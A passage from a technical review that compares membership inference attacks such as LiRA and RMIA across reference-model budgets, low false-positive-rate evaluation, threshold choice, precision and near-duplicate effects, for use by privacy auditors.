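where θ₁ to θ_K are the reference models. Since e to the power of minus the loss is the model's confidence, this is just the logarithm of r(x). Lassila and colleagues prove that BASE and online RMIA with γ = 1 are equivalent: for any threshold on one score, some threshold on the other classifies every record identically. Brännvall ran both and got the same AUC on every dataset at every budget. BASE does this without population records, so the attacker queries the models only about the records under test.

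The main RMIA results also use altered copies of each picture. With 18 copies, x beats z if at least ten of them beat z, meaning that the tenth-highest of the 18 ratios is at least γ times r(z). The tenth-highest ratio replaces r(x), so the ranking still depends on one number per record. This assumes that z is unaltered, as in Zarifzadeh and colleagues' description. If z were altered along with x, the z records could affect the ranking.

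The researchers' own figures suggest that RMIA's lead over Attack R comes partly from using several copies of each picture and partly from correcting for missing IN models. With 127 OUT models on CIFAR-10, offline RMIA's AUC is 0.073 higher. The lead falls to 0.043 when RMIA, like Attack R, uses only one copy of each picture. Turning off the correction lowered RMIA's AUC by up to 5.5%, which is about the size of the remaining lead.

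LiRA's results also suggest that the population comparison matters little. LiRA lacks that comparison at every budget, so if it mattered much, LiRA should trail RMIA even with 254 models. But with that many models and one copy of each picture, LiRA nearly matches RMIA on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 0.689 for online LiRA and 0.692 for online RMIA. A likelier explanation for the gap at small budgets is that RMIA has less to estimate. It needs one average per record, while LiRA needs two means and some estimate of the variances. With four reference models, LiRA estimates each mean from about two values.

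### When is it worth estimating more?

Brännvall arranges the attacks by how much they estimate for each record:

| Attack | Quantities estimated for each record |
|---|---|
| BASE1 (RMIA with γ = 1) | One average over all reference models |
| BASE2 | An IN mean and an OUT mean |
| BASE3 | Two means and one shared variance |
| BASE4 (LiRA with 64 or more models) | Two means and two variances |

If the IN and OUT curves for a record have the same variance, the logarithm of LiRA's ratio simplifies to

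$$\log\Lambda=\frac{\mu_{in}-\mu_{out}}{\sigma^2}\left(\phi-\frac{\mu_{in}+\mu_{out}}{2}\right)$$

The bracket measures how far the target model's value lies above the midpoint between the two means. The fraction in front determines how strongly that distance counts as evidence. RMIA in effect assumes that the fraction is the same for every record. If it were, only the distance would matter, and a single average per record would be enough to estimate it. But training changes the values of some records far more than others, and LiRA can use these differences once it has enough models to measure them.

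Brännvall, who wrote neither the LiRA nor the RMIA paper, tested how many reference models are enough by running the attacks on 12 testbeds. These were three image datasets and three tabular datasets, each with two types of network. The attacks used from 4 to 254 reference models, and each result is an average over 32 target models. The targets and reference models came from one shared pool, so the 32 runs are not fully independent.

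The main finding is that simple attacks do better with few models and complex ones with many, with the change at around 32 to 64 models. But at small budgets, the comparison is between RMIA and BASE4, which, unlike the released LiRA, estimates separate variances even from a handful of models. The next table shows the share of members found at 1% FPR in Brännvall's online results, averaged over the 12 testbeds.

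| Reference models | RMIA (γ = 1) | BASE4 | LiRA as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.7% | 7.1% | 20.6% |
| 64 | 19.2% | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| 254 | 19.7% | 28.3% | 28.3% |

With eight models, RMIA finds more than twice as many members as BASE4 but fewer than the released LiRA. LiRA leads on eight of the 12 testbeds, RMIA leads on three, and they tie on one. RMIA's three wins are small and come from CIFAR-10 and Purchase100. LiRA's largest lead is 58.7% against 35.1%, on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 network. LiRA leads on ten testbeds with 64 models and on all 12 with 254. Brännvall advises auditors with small budgets to use RMIA or BASE, but these figures support that advice only when the alternative is a version of LiRA that few people would run with eight models.

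These results do not refute the claim that RMIA works well with a single reference model, because the smallest budget was four models. The offline results are also hard to interpret, because Brännvall describes RMIA's offline score as unmodified, which would leave out its correction for missing IN models. At 64 models, offline LiRA found 21.6% of members on average and offline RMIA found 18.0%, but RMIA would probably have done better with the correction.

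The two groups disagree about CIFAR-10 even when the attacks use many reference models. Brännvall reports online AUCs of 0.720 for LiRA and 0.691 for RMIA with 64 models, whereas Zarifzadeh and colleagues find RMIA slightly ahead with 254. Altered pictures do not obviously explain the disagreement, since they helped both attacks about equally in the 2024 tests. Brännvall also repeated the comparison on separate models trained without altered pictures, and RMIA again trailed LiRA with 64 reference models.

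RMIA does better than LiRA when the models leak very little. Brännvall retrained four testbeds with differential privacy, which adds noise during training, and attacked them with 64 reference models. At the highest noise level, the only one with a meaningful privacy guarantee, RMIA had the best AUC on all four, between 0.522 and 0.535, while LiRA's was between 0.505 and 0.511. Neither attack is much use at that noise level, but the pattern fits the explanation about estimation, because trying to measure differences between records mostly adds error when noise hides most of them.

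Lassila and colleagues offer another reason for LiRA's uneven results, which is that the Gaussian assumption holds better in some cases than in others. On networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, they found that LiRA improved greatly with 64 or 128 reference models on two small datasets but only modestly on some larger ones. Brännvall's tests cast doubt on this as a general explanation. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, 74% of the IN distributions failed a test of normality, yet LiRA's lead over RMIA is widest there. With one type of network on CIFAR-10, only about 6% failed, and LiRA's lead is small.

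### A smoother version of LiRA

At 64 models, LiRA switches abruptly from a global variance to one estimated only from the individual record's values. Brännvall proposes a replacement called BaVarIA, which blends the two. In the variant BaVarIA-n, the global variance counts roughly as two extra observations, so it makes up about a third of the estimate for a record with four IN models and has little effect for a record with 127.

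With 64 models, BaVarIA-n found more members than LiRA at 1% FPR on all 12 testbeds, by between 0.25 and 0.91 percentage points. Its offline gains were larger, up to 8.3 points, but it did worse than offline LiRA on both CIFAR-10 testbeds. With eight models, the two attacks performed similarly. These results come from the attack's developer, but the method is a small change to LiRA and needs no tuning for each dataset.

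### Language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried both RMIA and LiRA on language models, then chose LiRA for a much larger study because they found it more effective in that setting. For that study, they trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. One of them, Milad Nasr, also co-wrote the LiRA paper.

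When Hayes and colleagues tested LiRA against a model with 140 million parameters, its AUC rose by 13.3% as the number of reference models went from 1 to 8, by another 7.6% from 8 to 64, and by only 0.2% from 128 to 256. The AUC never reached 0.7. They settled on 128 reference models, and LiRA would also be the better choice at that number according to Brännvall's results. Their choice is therefore little guidance on which attack to use on a language model when the auditor can train only one or two reference models.

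### Choosing an attack

An auditor with one reference model should use RMIA with its offline correction. If the auditor has 64 or more reference models and a list of the records to test, LiRA or BaVarIA-n is the better choice, unless the target model was trained with enough noise to hide most of the signal.

With four to about 32 reference models, it makes sense to run both attacks, since training those models takes nearly all of the computation and both attacks can use the same ones. The auditor can choose between them by treating one reference model as a practice target, much as RMIA's developers do to set their correction. LiRA should keep its global variance with this few models, because in Brännvall's tests with eight models, estimating a separate variance for each record cut the share of members found from 20.6% to 7.1%.

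## What do results at very low false-positive rates show?

An attack with a very low FPR flags almost no non-members, so its TPR is the share of members that an attacker can identify with some confidence. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* argues for judging attacks by this number. For example, one attack might always be right about a particular 0.1% of people and guess at random about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first can establish whether a particular person is a member.

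In a similar case with a real attack, a simple loss threshold guessed membership in a CIFAR-10 model's training set correctly 60% of the time. Yet among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident of membership, only 48% were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. The attack was good at ruling images out but useless for identifying members, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. The AUC doesn't show this because it averages over all FPRs, including those above 50%, which no practical attacker would accept.

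One kind of error can also do much more harm than the other. In a data extraction attack, the attacker generates many candidate records and uses membership inference to pick out the real ones. Missing a few real records barely hurts the attacker, but false positives make the output worthless.

### The other end of the curve

Ye and colleagues agree that accuracy alone says little, but they want auditors to report the whole curve. One of their reasons is that differential privacy limits both kinds of error. In its simplest form, with privacy parameter ε, it guarantees that

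$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\text{FPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

The first inequality limits how confidently an attacker can identify members, and the second does the same for non-members. For an attack with a TPR of 99.9% and an FPR of 50%, the first inequality requires ε to be at least 0.7, which would be a fairly strong guarantee, but the second requires it to be at least 6.2, which is a weak one. An auditor who looked only at low FPRs would miss this leak. If a model's training set included everyone who had passed a security check, for example, proof that someone was absent from it would reveal that they had not passed.

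The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* also recommends publishing full ROC curves, with the TPR at one low FPR as an optional summary. Zarifzadeh and colleagues argue that low FPRs matter mainly when an attacker tests a huge number of non-members, as in data reconstruction. That seems too narrow, because the 0.1% of people in the example above are exposed no matter how many others the attacker tests.

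### Choosing the threshold in advance

As Ye and colleagues point out, a real attacker has to set the threshold without knowing which records are non-members. The attacker cannot tell from LiRA's ratio which threshold will produce a given FPR.

RMIA can avoid this problem when γ = 1. A record's score is then the share of population records whose ratio is no higher than its own. An ordinary non-member is another draw from the population, so it has a 1% chance of ranking in the top 1%. The FPR is therefore about 1 − β, where β is the score threshold, and an attacker who wants an FPR of 1% sets β to 0.99. An FPR of 0.01% requires at least 10,000 population records, because 0.01% of a smaller set is less than one record.

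Zarifzadeh and colleagues plot the FPR against β for CIFAR-10 and find that it falls along with 1 − β. This test is nearly circular because, by default, they use all of the target model's non-members as population records. They are therefore ranking the non-members against one another, and 1% of them will necessarily be in the top 1%. An outsider with fresh population data would get the same result only if those data resembled the non-members under test.

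The relation also does not hold at γ = 2, the setting in the main experiments, where the FPR falls faster than 1 − β. In the offline attack, the correction for missing IN models is only approximate, so the attacker should check the threshold on non-members that the reference models have not seen.

### What zero errors can establish

Zarifzadeh and colleagues also report the TPR at zero FPR, which is the share of members that score higher than every non-member. Their CIFAR-10 tests have about 25,000 non-members for each target model, so an FPR of 0.01% amounts to two or three false positives. An attack with no false positives in this sample could still have a true FPR slightly above 0.01%. If the true rate were 0.012%, a sample of 25,000 would contain no false positives about 5% of the time, so 0.012% is the upper 95% confidence bound.

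ImageNet has about 600,000 non-members, which lowers the bound to 0.0005% and makes zero FPR a much stricter test on that dataset. At zero FPR with one reference model, RMIA identified 0.51% of CIFAR-10 members and 0.01% of ImageNet members. Some of that gap may come from the stricter test rather than lower leakage.

The true-positive rate (TPR) at a zero false-positive rate (FPR) is unstable because a single non-member, the one with the highest score, sets the threshold. With one reference model on CIFAR-100, RMIA's TPR at zero FPR averaged 0.77% across ten target models, with a standard deviation of 0.74 percentage points. On CINIC-10, both figures were 0.32. By contrast, the AUC on CIFAR-100 was 0.872, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Averaging over ten models reduces the uncertainty, so these results can still support a rough comparison between attacks. But someone auditing a single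 model could easily get a result near zero or twice the average.

### How common are members?

Researchers usually test equal numbers of members and non-members. Outside the laboratory, members may be rare, and then even a low FPR can produce many false accusations. The precision of an attack, the share of flagged records that really are members, follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

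where π is the share of members among the records tested. With one reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA had a TPR of 1.19% at an FPR of 0.01%. If an attacker could achieve the same rates on a million records, the results would be:

| Members among the records tested | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 1,190 | 90 | 93% |
| 1% | 119 | 99 | 55% |
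| 0.1% | 12 | 100 | 11% |

At very low false-positive rates, a small error in the measured rate can change precision a lot. If the true rate were 0.03%, precision would fall from 55% to 29% when 1% of the tested records are members.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* uses TPR and FPR rather than precision because they do not depend on how common members are, which is often unknown. That is a good reason to publish them, but anyone who intends to act on a flagged record also needs to know the precision, calculated for several plausible values of π.

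### Non-members from other sources

An FPR also depends on which non-members the researcher tests. Ye and colleagues recommend drawing them from the same distribution as the training data, since otherwise the attack may detect only a difference between sources. In one set of tests, Zarifzadeh and colleagues deliberately used non-members from a different distribution. They were considering data reconstruction, where most of the candidates an attacker must filter out look nothing like the training data. They acknowledge that these results are not comparable with results from the usual membership inference game.

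Shokri and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models offline with 127 reference models, using CINIC-10 images as the non-members. RMIA's AUC was at least 21% higher than Attack R's and LiRA's. When the non-members were pure noise, RMIA's AUC was at least 61% higher, and LiRA did much worse than chance.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues attribute these results to the comparison with population records, but the offline correction is a likelier explanation. The results come from one target model, where that comparison cannot reverse the order of two records. The researchers also set the correction's parameter a to 0, instead of the 0.3 they used elsewhere for CIFAR-10. With a at 0, Pr(x) is at least 0.5 for every record, so an image can no longer get a high ratio if the target model has little confidence in its label.

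As CINIC-10 images gradually replaced the ordinary non-members, RMIA's AUC rose because most of the new images were easy to reject. Its TPR at zero FPR tended to fall because a few of the new images got very high scores. An attacker filtering reconstructed data should therefore expect to find a smaller share of members at zero FPR than in the standard tests.

### LiRA under harder conditions

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues combined several of these difficulties. They trained models with stronger regularisation, which discourages memorisation, for example by altering the training images more heavily. They chose thresholds using reference models alone and calculated precision for several proportions of members. For each setup they trained 256 models and attacked each one using the median threshold from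 the other 255. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for online LiRA at an intended FPR of 0.001%.

| Training of the target models | Accuracy on new images | Members flagged | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA tests | 93.6% | 3.99% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Stronger regularisation | 94.1% | 0.22% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Stronger regularisation, after pretraining on ImageNet | 97.0% | 0.08% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

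The more accurate models leaked less, and the attack's positive results on them were less reliable. When the researchers instead chose each threshold using the target model's own labelled records, precision was 100% in every row. This was inevitable because 0.001% of 25,000 non-members is less than one record, so no false positives were allowed.

The precision figures are averages over models, so they don't show severe failures on some models. In the second row, the mean FPR was 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466 percentage points. One model with an FPR of 7.5% and 255 others near 0.002% would produce roughly these values. If members made up 1% of the records, only about 6% of all the records flagged across the 256 models would be members. Using one global variance made LiRA steadier, with an average precision of 80.1% in the same setting.

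Jebreel and colleagues say an outsider's only realistic option is to set thresholds using reference models. But an attacker with fresh population data could run those records through the target model and set the threshold from their scores, as Attack P and RMIA do. This would probably have revealed a model with an FPR of 7.5%, although targeting an FPR of 0.001% would take at least 100,000 records. The study did not test RMIA, so whether RMIA's precision would hold up better is unknown.

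### Do repeated runs flag the same records?

Jebreel and colleagues also repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seeds. They counted an image as flagged in a run if LiRA identified it as a member for at least one of the 128 models trained on it. At an intended FPR of 0.001%, about half of the images flagged in at least one of two runs were flagged in both. Across all 12 runs, 4,833 images were flagged at least once but only 367 (7.6%) were flagged every time. Requiring 12 runs to agree is a strict test, but even two runs overlap too little for an auditor to treat one run's list as complete.

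The rankings were steadier, with an average rank correlation of 0.835 between two runs over all images. About 90% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% stayed in the top 6%. The top 1% was still unstable, with an overlap of 50% between two runs, compared with 72% for the top 10%. An auditor can therefore use LiRA to find a broad group of exposed records, but not to identify the few hundred most exposed ones from a single run.

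None of this makes a particular released model safe. If an attacker can tell that someone's record was used to train that model, the person is exposed, even if retraining with another seed might have hidden the record.

### One threshold for many people

A TPR at a low FPR is still an average over people. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Michael Aerni and colleagues in which the average TPR was 4% at an FPR of 0.1%, but the TPR for some individual records reached 99.9%.

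The FPR is also an average, because researchers usually pool the scores of many records and apply one threshold to all of them. An FPR of 1% could mean that each record has a 1% chance of a false alarm, or that one record in ten has a 10% chance and the rest have none. Jälkö and colleagues compared pooled LiRA scores with a separate calculation for each record, using 4,096 models. They found that pooling gave records uneven FPRs and overstated the average TPR at 1% FPR. They propose rescaling each record's scores by the mean and spread of its OUT-model scores before pooling, which gives every record about the same FPR. With this change, 64 reference models were enough to get close to the results of the separate calculation.

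Setting RMIA's threshold in advance has the same limitation. A β of 0.99 gives a false-positive rate of about 1% for a randomly chosen non-member, but the rate for a particular person's record could be much higher or lower.

Jälkö and colleagues identify another source of error. Researchers usually draw every reference model's training set from one fixed pool, so the sets overlap and the models vary less than they would with fresh data. If each set contains half the pool, as in the RMIA experiments, the variance due to the choice of data is only about half what it should be. If all the variance came from that source and the outputs followed bell curves, a true AUC of 0.70 would appear as 0.77. Doubling the variance corrects for this, but it can overcorrect when much of the variation comes from the randomness of training, as it did on the Adult census data.

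The researchers used LiRA scores, but the target models in such experiments come from the same pool, so results for RMIA are probably too high as well. The bias should matter less when comparing attacks on the same models.

### Near-duplicates

Even an attack with a well-chosen threshold can produce false positives when the training data contain close copies of the records being tested. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied news articles that appear in slightly different versions on several sites in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. They fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on such articles and set LiRA's threshold for an FPR of 1%, using models trained on neither the article nor any variant of it. When they tested articles that were absent from the training data but had a variant in it, LiRA wrongly classified 99.7% of them as members.

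On Wikipedia passages, a near-duplicate raised the FPR from 1.4% to 81.0%. In both experiments, records without near-duplicates had FPRs close to the intended level, so a badly chosen threshold does not explain the result.

Removing near-duplicates from the training data did not prevent high FPRs. Liu and colleagues removed news articles whose similarity was 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, then retrained the model. At an intended FPR of 5%, articles with a less similar variant still in the data had FPRs of 92% or more. Paraphrases that shared little wording with the original raised the FPR much less, to 10%.

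The overall FPR depends on how many of the tested non-members have near-duplicates. If one in 100 does, and the attack wrongly flags those records at the rate found for news articles, an intended FPR of 1% becomes about 2%. RMIA has no obvious protection against this, because its ratio also rises when the target model has learned a record's content from a close copy that was missing from most of the reference models' training data.

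How much this matters depends on what the test is for. A person whose details appear in two versions of an article may be equally exposed whichever version the developer used. But in a copyright dispute over one text, the same result would be a false accusation. Liu and colleagues could reliably detect whether a model had trained on some version of a news article, with an AUC of 0.98. They recommend that auditors report this broader finding and give no verdict on the exact text unless they can rule out near-duplicates.
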